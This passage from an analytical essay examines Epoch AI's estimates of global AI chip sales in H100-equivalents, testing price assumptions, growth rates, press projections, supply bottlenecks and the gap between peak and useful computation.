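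The intervals don't account for what is missing from the database. It leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi line and chips from the startups Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. Epoch thinks all the omitted makers together hold less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, partly because it would have heard about anyone selling on AMD's scale. Meta, for instance, said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch also counts sales of the L40, a lesser Nvidia data-center chip, as zero, leaves out sales before the start dates in the table, and doesn't subtract retired chips.

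Epoch last updated the database on November 24, 2026. The latest total in its methodology is the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, more than half of them in that year. Much of the increase over the launch figure comes from adding the rest of the fourth quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a ranking in the same unit, puts that quarter's total at about 4.5 million H100e, of which Nvidia shipped 2.96 million and Google 976,000.

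### From a price error to a unit error

Estimates of chip sales based on revenue depend heavily on the assumed price. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI lists about 541,000 B300s, then Nvidia's newest chip, at $43,000 each, or $23.3 billion in total. Epoch calculated the number of chips by assigning part of Nvidia's revenue to the B300 and dividing by the price. The revenue is more certain than the price, so any error in the price directly affects the estimated number of chips.

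If buyers paid 20% more than assumed, or $51,600 per chip, the $23.3 billion bought 451,000 chips, 17% fewer. If they paid 20% less, it bought 676,000, or 25% more. Each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the entry's computing power could be anywhere from 1.14 million to 1.71 million H100e, with a central estimate of 1.37 million. Epoch's interval is 461,000 to 638,000 chips, so a 20% price error either way would put the true number outside it.

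An error of that size is possible because there is little direct evidence of B300 prices. The bank HSBC estimated $3 million for a system of 72 chips, or about $42,000 per chip. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million for one, or $51,000 to $55,000 per chip, but it buys fewer than the largest cloud companies. Both prices include networking equipment. Epoch added 10% to 20% to its price range for the older B200 and arrived at $38,000 to $49,000.

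Adding up many entries doesn't necessarily remove such errors. If Epoch has the B300's price wrong, it repeats the mistake in every quarter that Nvidia sells the chip.

### Nvidia's own count

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare direct check on such estimates in late 2025. He said that by October Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million GPUs of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Both figures exclude China.

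The second figure, 6 million Blackwell GPUs, counts dies, as small print on Huang's slide showed. A Blackwell chip has two dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package. Customers and analysts normally call the whole package a GPU, as does Epoch, and by that definition Nvidia had shipped 3 million. Multiplying 6 million by the speed of a full B200 would therefore double the estimate of Blackwell's computing power.

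Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, which are 8% above and 15% below Nvidia's figures, respectively. This is close for an estimate based on press reports of prices. If Nvidia's figures are exact, Epoch's total is about 0.9 million H100e too low, since each missing Blackwell chip counts for more than each surplus Hopper. The shortfall would be smaller if many of the missing chips were B100s, a slower Blackwell model that Epoch groups with the B200.

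Epoch's Hopper estimate agrees with Nvidia's disclosure partly because Epoch fitted its model to that disclosure, so the agreement is not an independent test. In January 2026, Epoch found a bug that had made its code use higher Nvidia prices than intended. With the bug fixed, the model estimated more H100s and H200s than Nvidia said it had shipped, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed.

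Huang also said that the 4 million Hopper chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to them, which at $25,000 each would mean 5 million chips. Rounding, sales of complete servers and the omission of the L40 could each explain part of the difference, but Epoch has not established the cause. The Blackwell comparison is the better test because Epoch made no adjustment to close the gap there.

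### Weaker evidence for Amazon and Huawei

Epoch's estimate for Amazon had no such check. At launch, Epoch put the number of Trainium2s, Amazon's main AI chip, at 2.5 million by the end of 2025. It started from two data centers that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Satellite images and company statements suggested that these held about 1.3 million Trainium2s, which Epoch judged to be about half of the total. Epoch considered 2 million to 3 million plausible and noted in its table that it was relatively confident the number was above 2 million.

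In February 2026 Amazon said that 1.4 million chips had "landed". In March, Epoch cut its estimate to match, a reduction of about 0.7 million H100e. The original estimate was 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Most of the error came from assuming that the two sites held only half of the chips, but Epoch also lowered its count for those sites to about 1 million. The new figure is still slightly ambiguous, because "landed" could mean delivered or already running.

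The first estimate for Amazon's chips was entered in a database of sales, but it came from scaling up a count of installed systems. So for those chips, comparing Epoch's sales total with its count of data centers would have been partly circular.

Epoch has no revenue model for Huawei and relies on outside estimates, which vary widely for 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Huawei Ascend chips, the broker Bernstein 700,000, and the US Commerce Department 200,000, though the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch chose 800,000, mostly because SemiAnalysis gave the most detail, and converts that to 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

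That interval is too narrow for evidence of this kind. Bernstein's forecast, which expected an even split between Huawei's faster and slower models, comes to about 390,000 H100e at Epoch's conversion rates, which is below the interval. Epoch warns readers not to take its ranges for Huawei's unit numbers too literally. This uncertainty has a small effect on the world total, since Huawei accounts for about 5% of the computing power sold in 2025, but a large effect on an estimate of China's own production.

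### Two series for the same chips

Epoch's two Nvidia estimates started from the same company accounts, so comparing them shows how much the other assumptions matter. For the Hopper generation at the end of 2023, the early estimate is 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16 bits. One H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in that format, so the estimate equals 0.47 million H100e. The quarterly entries in the sales database, as of January 2026, add up to 1.04 million H100e, more than twice as much.

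Most of the gap arises because the early estimate counts chips three months after their sale, while the database counts them immediately. The database had only 0.60 million H100e of Hopper chips by the end of September 2023, so the delay explains 0.44 million of the 0.57 million difference, or about three-quarters. The delay has such a large effect because Nvidia's H100 sales were growing so fast that the last three months of 2023 accounted for over 40% of all Hopper sales through the end of that year.

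Product mix explains only a small part of the remaining 0.13 million. Older chips of the A100's generation made up about 23% of the capacity that the early estimate added in 2023, compared with 18% in the database for the twelve months to September. If the early estimate used the database's mix, it would have only about 0.03 million H100e more of Hopper chips. Prices probably account for most of the rest, and the following quarters support this. The table compares each quarter in the database with the next one in the early estimate to remove the delay.

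| Database, sold by the end of | Hopper chips (million H100e) | Early estimate, three months later (million H100e) | Early estimate as a share of database |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 77% |
| December 2023 | 1.04 | 0.91 | 87% |
| March 2024 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 88% |
| June 2024 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 92% |
| September 2024 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 97% |

The early estimate catches up steadily. An assumed price that starts too high and then falls by 30% a year would produce this pattern, because dividing revenue by that price gives too few chips at first and too many later.

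By the end of 2024, the two totals for all Nvidia chips look similar, at 3.9 million H100e in the early estimate and 4.7 million in the database, partly because large differences cancel. Because of the delay, the early estimate leaves out the roughly 1.24 million H100e that Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024. But it includes about 0.5 million H100e more of the A100's generation than the database does, and 0.08 million of the generation before that.

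Some of those extra A100s are chips that Nvidia sold before 2022, when the database begins. The others come from the price assumption. For sales in 2022, the early estimate implies about 1.7 million A100s at an average of around $7,000, while the database has 0.73 million at $10,000 to $15,000. Press reports from 2023 put the price at about $10,000 or more, so the database is probably more accurate. The early estimate has more than twice as many A100s for 2022 as the database, but the two methods' totals for the end of 2024 differ by only about 16%, so comparing only those totals would hide the disagreement.

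## How much the assumed growth rate changes a projection

Epoch AI's two totals for Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024 differed by only about 16%, but its published growth rates differ much more. In early 2025 it put growth at 2.3x a year, in January 2026 at 3.3x, and in October 2026 at 2.5x. A forecaster could find a reason to use any of the three.

Assuming growth of 3.3x a year instead of 2.5x makes a one-year projection only about a third higher, but a five-year projection four times as high.

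| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Doubling time | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3x | Nvidia's stock since 2019 | 10 months | 12x | 64x |
| 2.5x | AI chip sales since 2024 | 9 months | 16x | 98x |
| 2.7x | Bottom of the interval around 3.3x | 8 months | 20x | 140x |
| 3.3x | AI chip sales since 2022 | 7 months | 36x | 390x |
| 4.1x | Top of the interval around 3.3x | 6 months | 69x | 1,160x |

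The range from 2.7x to 4.1x a year is the 90% interval around a single estimate. After five years, a projection using the top rate is eight times one using the bottom rate. The range may still be too narrow, because Epoch calculated it from the standard error of a steady exponential trend. That method allows for scatter around the trend but not for a change in the trend.

If a forecaster's starting total is too high by a factor of 1.5, the projection for every later year is too high by the same factor, for a given growth rate. An error in the growth rate compounds each year, so for a five-year projection, checking the growth rate is more useful than refining the estimated price of a B300.

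### Why Epoch's three rates differ

| Published | Growth per year | Makers | What is growing | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2.3x (2.2x to 2.5x) | Nvidia | Stock, minus failed chips | Since 2019 |
| January 2026 | 3.3x (2.7x to 4.1x) | All in the sales database | New capacity per quarter | Since 2022 |
| October 2026 | 2.5x | All in the sales database | New capacity per quarter | Since 2024 |

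The first two intervals don't overlap, so either the estimates measure different things or at least one interval is too narrow. The estimates differ in the makers covered, the quantity measured and the starting date, but none of these explains most of the gap.

Nvidia's entries in Epoch's sales table grow from 0.27 million H100e for 2022 to 3.3 million for 2024, or about 3.5x a year. Since this is for Nvidia alone, adding other makers did not cause the jump from 2.3x to 3.3x, though adding them partway through may have raised the result slightly. The table includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from the first quarter of 2024. Their share in the table at that point is 25%, although Epoch says they made less than 10% of production then and that the effect is therefore probably minimal. If they had held a 25% share in every earlier quarter, leaving them out of those quarters would have raised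 a trend fitted to 15 quarters from about 2.9x to 3.3x a year.

The choice between measuring the total stock and measuring the capacity added each year explains even less of the gap. In the early estimate, the stock grew 2.3x a year from 2019 to 2024, and the capacity added each year grew a little under 2.5x a year. Starting that series later would have widened the gap, because its stock grew only 2.1x a year between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024.

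Most of the gap comes from revised data for 2022. The table compares the two estimates for the same Nvidia sales, with the early estimate's three-month delay removed.

| Nvidia chips sold in | Early estimate (million H100e) | Sales database (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 2023 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| January to September 2024 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The early estimate has twice as much capacity for 2022 as the database, probably because it assumes a low price for the A100. Sales therefore grew 1.6x from 2022 to 2023 in the early estimate and 4.1x in the database. A wrong price in the first years of a series can badly distort the growth rate, even though it has little effect on the latest total.

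The later drop from 3.3x to 2.5x is different because growth did slow. In the database, Nvidia's quarterly sales of computing power hardly changed between the second and fourth quarters of 2022. They then grew 5.8x by the end of 2023 and 2.8x over the following year. The 3.3x trend averages a flat period, a surge and a slower period, so it describes none of them well. Epoch AI estimates that growth for all makers was roughly 6x in 2023, and attributes the surge to demand after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which Nvidia met with the new H100.

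Nvidia's accounts show the same slowdown without any assumption about chip prices. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's computing revenue as $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023, $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after, so revenue grew 3.4x and then 2.6x. Epoch AI says growth in Nvidia's AI sales has since settled at about 70% a year.

Epoch AI found some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but says that it is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. The lack of significance doesn't show that growth has been steady, because two and a half years provide only about ten quarterly figures, too few to detect a moderate slowdown.

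Measuring growth over a short period can also make it look too fast. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026. If it kept doubling every quarter, it would grow 16x in a year.

### Series that start late

A running total that begins in 2022 starts near zero because it omits the AI chips sold earlier. The first entry in Epoch's sales table is 46,554 H100e of A100s, which Nvidia sold in February and March 2022, but Nvidia had already been selling data-center chips for years. In the early estimate, 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s was in operation in the first quarter of 2022, or about 0.4 million H100e at 16 bits. Since that estimate includes too many A100s for 2022, it may include too many for earlier years as well, so the table also shows the effect of a starting stock half as large.

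| Year | Growth of Nvidia's stock, counted from zero in 2022 | Starting with 0.2 million H100e | Starting with 0.4 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Undefined | 2.3x | 1.7x |
| 2023 | 5.1x | 3.3x | 2.6x |
| 2024 | 3.4x | 3.1x | 2.9x |

If the estimate includes no chips from before 2022, growth appears to slow sharply between 2023 and 2024, whereas it speeds up every year with the larger base. The missing chips can therefore reverse the trend in growth, although by 2025 they are too small a share of the total to matter.

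The 3.3x estimate avoids most of this problem because Epoch AI fitted it to quarterly sales. Similarly, Epoch's analysis of who owns AI chips starts its comparison in 2024 because Epoch has tracked Google's TPUs only since 2023, and it warns that totals based on less than a year of past data are unstable.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a newsletter article published in the second quarter of 2026, claims that the world's AI computing capacity has increased by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022. Epoch's total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would have grown to about 30 million by May 2026. For the claim to be true, the world must have started 2022 with only 30,000 H100e, less than Nvidia alone sold in February and March of that year.

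Dividing 30 million by the first entry in the table gives about 640, so a late start could explain much of the exaggeration. If 0.4 million H100e already existed, the increase is about 75-fold, and if 0.2 million did, it is about 150-fold. The claim also fails if it refers to sales, because a 1,000-fold increase in four years and four months would require sales to grow 4.9x a year, well above the top of Epoch's interval.

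### The New York Times projection

Satariano, Mozur and colleagues wrote in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world's data centers held about 20 million AI chips, and that this number would double roughly every nine months to reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. They attributed the figures to Epoch AI. The New York Times published the article on July 29, 2026, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, a semiconductor industry newsletter.

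The end of 2028 is 29 months after the article's date, which allows 3.2 doublings of nine months each. Multiplying 20 million by the resulting factor of 9.3 gives 187 million, close to the published figure. A different doubling time or starting date gives a very different result. Epoch's own total of 20 million H100e covers chips sold by the end of 2025, seven months before the article.

| Doubling time | End of 2028, if the total was 20 million in July 2026 | End of 2028, if it was 20 million at the end of 2025 |
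|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 350 million | 710 million |
| 9 months | 190 million | 320 million |
| 12 months | 110 million | 160 million |

Moving the starting date by seven months changes the projection that assumes a nine-month doubling time by about 70%. The date also affects the implied doubling time. Satariano and colleagues put the world total at 2.4 million H100e in March 2024. It then doubled about every nine months if it reached 20 million in July 2026, or about every seven if it reached 20 million at the end of 2025. The first column of results is therefore consistent with a nine-month doubling time and the second with a seven-month one, at least over that period.

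A delay between sale and use could reconcile the projection with Epoch's sales data. Suppose the industry sold about 13 million H100e in 2025 and sales grow 2.5x a year. Cumulative sales would reach about 345 million H100e by the end of 2028. If chips take six months to come online, about 217 million of those would be running by then. The 20 million figure could also be right for chips running in July 2026, even though buyers had received many more.

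The doubling applies to computing power, although the article first applies it to the number of chips. The same figure of 200 million for the end of 2028 appears later in the article as "H100 equivalents". If every chip were as fast as a B300, that would be only 79 million chips. Readers who take 200 million as a count of chips might overestimate how many chips factories have to make.

Other reports also mix up the two units. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, an article on Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, says that computing capacity had reached 17.1 million GPUs, but later describes it as the equivalent of 17.1 million high-end chips like the H100.

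### Why growth rates break

Extending a trend assumes that whatever allowed the past growth will keep growing at the same pace. Growth in AI chips depends on several industries that expand at different speeds.

An AI chip needs logic, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds it data. Advanced packaging joins the two. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that packaging and HBM limited the production of AI chips in 2025, while the supply of logic did not. Making more logic would therefore not have raised the total on its own. Memory now makes up nearly two-thirds of an AI chip's component cost, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a rise in memory prices reduces how much computing power each dollar buys.

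The biggest limit on AI compute can change. *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, discusses logic, memory and power as the main constraints. Patel expects the biggest constraint by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. He doesn't expect power to be a problem in the United States.

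Power could still slow growth worldwide. SemiAnalysis estimates that all data centers used 64 gigawatts last year and expects this to quadruple by the end of 2030, as Satariano and colleagues report. AI data centers accounted for about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, according to Business Today. If other data centers don't grow, AI could use about 222 gigawatts by the end of 2030, or 7.5 times as much as in late 2025.

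Computing power per watt is also rising. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while its listing of data-center research says that record power capacity doubles every ten months. These figures imply that computing power per watt grows about 1.4x a year, or sixfold in five years. AI computing power could then grow about 45-fold by 2030, or 2.1x a year, which is less than half of the 98-fold growth in the compounding table. This calculation is rough because it applies two years of data from record-setting sites to the whole world. Still, it suggests that 2.5x annual growth through 2030 would need more power than SemiAnalysis expects or much faster gains in efficiency.

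Money may limit growth sooner. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI chips and data centers will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. This spending already takes most of the largest cloud companies' operating profit. Once a company spends more cash than its business brings in, it has to borrow, raise money from investors or slow its spending.

The growth of computing power is roughly the growth of spending multiplied by the growth in computing power per dollar. Epoch estimates that spending grows by about 70% a year and computing power per dollar by about 30%, which together give growth of 2.2x a year. If spending continued to grow by 70% a year for five years, it would reach about $14 trillion, or 13% of today's world output. That is about the share that made the bottom of Naik's range for all computers implausible. For computing power to grow by 2.5x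 a year with the same gains per dollar, spending would have to almost double every year.

Forecasts of spending also disagree. Satariano and colleagues cite Goldman Sachs, which projects that five large American companies will spend about $750 billion in 2026, up from roughly $400 billion, an increase of more than 70%. But the market-research firm IDC expects worldwide investment in AI infrastructure to grow by only about a third a year, from $318 billion in 2025 to over $1 trillion in 2029. If each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, the capacity added annually would grow only about 1.7x a year at IDC's rate.

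Some of the current growth depends on credit from the seller. According to Chip Briefing's summary of a July 2026 Financial Times column, Nvidia already guarantees $3.5 billion of its customers' loans. The column cites a report that Nvidia may offer OpenAI up to $250 billion in support. If customers couldn't repay, Nvidia would lose money and sales at the same time.

The date when growth slows can matter as much as the rate before it. Suppose again that the industry sold 13 million H100e in 2025 and had sold 20 million in total. If sales grow 2.5x a year through 2030, the total reaches about 2.2 billion H100e. If spending stops growing after 2027 and sales grow only because chips provide more computing power per dollar, the total reaches about 570 million. The first total is almost four times the second, which is about the same as the ratio between five years of growth at 3.3x a year and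 five years at 2.5x.

A defender of projections can reply that these limits are foreseeable and that forecasters can include them. Dean did this for the AI 2027 scenario by forecasting chip efficiency and chip production separately. Many orders are also known years in advance. In Patel's interview, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, points out that the $600 billion four companies plan to spend in 2026 would be enough to rent nearly 50 gigawatts of computing for a year. Far less than that will come online in 2026, so he infers that much of the money pays for later capacity.

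This is a good reply for the next two years or so, because companies have already begun building the data centers and buying the equipment, although they can still postpone or cancel. It is much weaker for 2030, because most of the chips in such a projection have no buyer yet. Epoch AI says there is no guarantee that rapid growth in spending will continue after 2026, but notes in the same article that the stock of computing power could keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat.

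### Forecasts that can now be scored

The forecasts that can be checked cover less than two years. Even a wrong growth rate causes only a limited error over that period, so checking these forecasts provides little evidence about the accuracy of five-year projections.

Dean forecast in April 2025 that the world's stock of AI-relevant compute would grow 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100e then to 100 million by the end of 2027. He expected chip efficiency to grow 1.35x a year and chip production 1.65x. His forecast implies a total of between 18 million and 23 million H100e at the end of 2025, depending on whether the starting total applies to April or January. Epoch's estimate for the same date is 20 million, which is within that range.

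Epoch estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024, or about 7 million including the chips sold before 2022. Dean's starting total was therefore too high and his growth rate too low, and the two errors canceled. Part of the difference may come from how he converted chips to H100e.

The errors will stop canceling if his growth rate remains too low. The stock would have to grow about 2.2x in each of 2026 and 2027 to reach 100 million by the end of 2027. If new capacity grows at Epoch's latest rate of 2.5x, the stock will reach about 137 million by then.

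Epoch AI's own early trend was also fairly accurate over one year. Epoch AI estimated the stock of Nvidia chips at about 3.9 million H100e at the end of 2024, and growth of 2.3x would have brought it to 9.0 million a year later. That estimate includes a three-month delay, so the projection should be compared with chips sold by September 2025. Total sales by then were 16.5 million H100e. Epoch AI says that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of all AI computing power, which would be at least 9.9 million H100e, so the projection was about 10% too low, or somewhat more.

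The 3.3x trend has been less accurate. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch's data, the combined peak speed of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6x between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Applying 3.3x growth to the mid-2025 total would therefore have overestimated the mid-2026 total by 27%.

A projection based on the past growth of individual systems would so far have been too low. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, but the record for the largest data center has since doubled every seven months. The comparison is imperfect because a data center can contain more than one supercomputer, and the newer trend covers only about two years. Over the same two years, worldwide chip sales grew more slowly than the 3.3x trend, so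 a forecaster could have overestimated the world total while underestimating the largest site.

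## From chip counts to useful computation

The growth rates in chip sales data describe peak performance. The useful computation that chips do also depends on the task, how well their memory and connections suit it, and how much of the time they run. If any of these changes, useful computation grows at a different rate from peak performance, even when the sales data are accurate.

### Small chips and large chips

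In the last quarter of 2023, Google received about 388,000 of its TPUv5e chips and Nvidia delivered about 422,000 H100-class chips, according to Epoch AI. The counts are similar, but Google's chips, which are small and designed for cheap inference, had less than a fifth of the peak performance of Nvidia's. The gap in spending was even wider. At Epoch AI's central price estimates, Google spent about $1 billion on the TPUs, while buyers spent about $13 billion on the Nvidia chips.

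Older chips also count for much less than an H100. Epoch AI lists 215,200 A100s sold in the third quarter of 2022, which equal 67,855 H100e, or about 0.32 each. The TPUv4i, an early inference chip, counts as only 0.07 H100e.

Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a total computing power of roughly 2 million H100e. Computing power grew faster than the number of chips and averaged 2.5 H100e per chip. A TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100e, so the shipments may have included a newer and faster model, though rounding could also explain the difference.

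### Number formats

The same chip has several peak speeds. The table gives Nvidia's ratings for the H100.

| Number format | One H100 (trillion FLOP/s) | One million H100s (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 67 | 6.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 16 bits | 989 | 9.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 8 bits | 1,979 | 2.0 × 10²¹ |

On the H100, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed, as usual, but going from 32 bits to 16 multiplies it by 15. This is because at 16 bits the chip uses tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying large grids of numbers. ALLPCB, an electronics website, puts the typical gain from going from 32 bits to 16 at about tenfold. The term "32 bits" is also ambiguous, because Nvidia offers a mode called TF32 that shortens the numbers before multiplying them and reaches about 495 trillion FLOP/s.

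The sum of a 16-bit total and an 8-bit total isn't the chips' speed in either format. Dividing one by the other is also misleading. China's official figure of 1,590 exaFLOP/s for the end of 2025 is probably a 16-bit total. Dividing it by the 4 × 10²² FLOP/s that Epoch's 20 million H100e can reach at 8 bits gives 4%. Converting the Chinese figure to about 1.6 million H100s and dividing by 20 million gives 8%.

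### What H100-equivalents leave out

H100-equivalents avoid this problem because Epoch AI rates every chip at 8 bits. Epoch chose that format because developers now use it widely for inference and the major AI labs also use it for training. Epoch also uses "dense" speeds rather than the figures Nvidia advertises for sparse data, which are twice as high because the chip can skip half of the multiplications.

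The speed ratio between most pairs of chips would be about the same in another number format. The newest chips are an exception because they can also calculate at 4 bits. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion FLOP/s in that format, about 4.5 times the H100's speed at 8 bits, the shortest format the H100's tensor cores support. But Epoch counts the B200 as about 2.5 H100e.

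The unit also ignores memory. The memory figures in the next table come from SemiAnalysis.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 141 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 2.5 | 180 | 8 |

An H200 has 76% more memory than an H100 and reads it 43% faster, but both count as one H100e. The difference in memory matters when a language model writes text. For each new token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) from memory.

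An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, or about 590 operations per byte. At 8 bits, each parameter takes up one byte, and producing a token requires about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A chip serving a single request therefore reaches at most 2/590 of its peak performance, or 0.3%. If it serves 100 requests together, it can use each parameter 100 times per reading and reach about a third of its peak. It needs about 300 simultaneous requests before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed, while an H200 needs about 200.

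A chip can serve fewer requests together when their texts are long. For each request, it stores intermediate results for the text already processed, in what developers call a cache. Different requests usually have different caches, so the chip has to store and read each one separately, and long caches fill its memory.

Epoch AI says its conversions to H100 equivalents (H100e) are most accurate for training, because arithmetic speed usually limits training before memory speed does. For other uses, it warns that an H100e of one chip model may be more or less effective than an H100e of another.

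Memory has historically improved more slowly than arithmetic. Longterm Wiki gives doubling times of about four years for memory size and speed, compared with 2.3 years for computing performance. At those rates, computing performance grows about 20-fold in a decade and memory speed only about fivefold. From the H100 to the B200, however, memory size, memory speed and 8-bit performance all rose by a factor of 2.2 to 2.5.

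Models too large for one chip also depend on the links between chips. Nvidia sells the B300 in ordinary servers and, as the GB300, in a rack that connects 72 GPUs. On paper, the GB300 is only 10% faster. SemiAnalysis' *B300 vs GB300 NVL72* reports benchmark tests in which the GB300 produced 2.1 times as many tokens per GPU at one response speed, 3.6 times as many at another, and the same number at a third. The gain from better links can therefore range from nothing to several times the output per GPU, depending on how quickly users want their answers.

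Extra memory can have a similarly uneven effect. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared two racks running a very large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The racks had the same number of GPUs, and both types of GPU count as about 2.5 H100e. The newer rack cost 20% more per hour. Based on its specifications, it should have produced at most 1.25 times as much output per dollar, but at its peak it produced 2.31 times as much. The average gain may be much smaller. SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to the newer rack's larger memory, which left room for a more efficient way of dividing up the model.

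Software can change the comparison even when the hardware stays the same. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes continuous gains in inference speed from better software on the same chips. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* adds that a model trained on one kind of chip may not run well on another without changes. Google sells access to its own chips, so it has an interest in steering buyers away from simple comparisons of peak speed, but the benchmarks support its point.

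### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index (IPI), which is meant to measure a chip's capacity for inference better than FLOP/s does. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when the model is working as an agent on a task with many steps. The index accounts for arithmetic speed, memory size, memory speed, the links between chips and support for short number formats.

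*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* models a demanding workload in which each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. Under these conditions, a GB300 has 8 times the capacity of an H200, although its peak 8-bit performance is only about 2.5 times as high.

Epoch applied the index to all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 and compared the total with the total a year earlier. Capacity for agents grew 4.6x, with a 90% interval of 4.2x to 5.1x, while the same chips' peak performance at 8 bits grew 2.6x. These rates correspond to doubling times of about five and a half months and almost nine months. The interval covers uncertainty about shipments and the mix of hardware, but not about whether the modeled workload resembles what people run.

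The faster growth comes mostly from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up 50% of peak performance but 73% of agent capacity, so each unit of their peak performance provided about 2.7 times as much agent capacity as a unit from the other chips. Google's TPUv7 accounted for another 14% of agent capacity.

Epoch checked the model by running Kimi K3, a large Chinese AI model, on the GB300, a Blackwell chip. Measured throughput was about half of the modeled figure. This would not affect the growth estimate if the index overstated every chip's capacity by the same factor, but a test of one chip can't show whether it did. If Blackwell chips had half of their modeled capacity and all other chips had the full amount, growth would fall from 4.6x to somewhat above 2.9x. It would be 2.9x if the mid-2025 total included no Blackwell chips, but Nvidia had already sold some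 by then.

Other measurements suggest that the index may understate Blackwell's advantage. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs H200*, the GB300 produced 12 to 19 times as many tokens per GPU as the H200 at three response speeds, compared with 8 times in Epoch's model. The tests used a different workload, so they don't refute the index, but they make it less likely that its faster growth comes only from overrating the new chips.

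The choice of workload is a more basic uncertainty. Nvidia reports that requests average about 27,000 tokens in a coding-agent benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis, a tenth of the length in Epoch's model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* uses three types of request instead of one and requires at least 35 output tokens per second. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that agent tasks vary substantially in how much memory and memory speed they need for a given amount of arithmetic. A conversion that is accurate for one kind of agent can therefore be wrong for another.

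The gap between the two growth rates will probably narrow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, while total capacity grew 4.6x. If the capacity added each year keeps growing 3.3x, the total will grow about 3.6x in the following year. Epoch also estimates that Nvidia's next step, from the GB300 to the VR200, will raise capacity per GPU only 2.2x.

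Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data center power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew faster, at about 4x a year, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

### From delivery to work

All of these measures describe what chips could do if they were running. For a delivered chip to do useful work, someone has to install it, power it, maintain it, assign it to a user or project, and keep it supplied with tasks.

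Epoch AI allows for installation time when it matches OpenAI's growing fleet to Nvidia's sales. If delivered capacity grows 2.5x a year, 93% of it is installed at any moment with a one-month delay, and 63% with a six-month delay.

Even installed chips may be idle. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's survey of large computing projects, warns, "A cluster is not always available capacity." A cloud company may have chips that no customer has rented, or a developer's chips may be unused until its next training run starts.

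Chips that serve users also need spare capacity for busy periods. The Next Platform's *We Need A Proper AI Inference Benchmark Test* describes an old rule of running business computers at 80% of capacity and keeping the other 20% for spikes in demand. If AI services follow a similar rule at their busiest times, their average utilization over a day must be lower.

### Failures and lifetimes

The two best-known failure records for large GPU systems differ widely. A GPU averaged about 2.9 years between failures in the Titan supercomputer and about 9 years during Meta's training of Llama 3.1. The systems used different generations of chips, and their operators may have defined failures differently. Meta's record also covers only 54 days, which is too short to show how chips wear out with age.

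Treating every failure as the end of a chip's life gives an upper limit on the losses. If the stock grows at a continuous rate g and chips fail at a constant rate h, the share still working is

Share working = g/(g + h)

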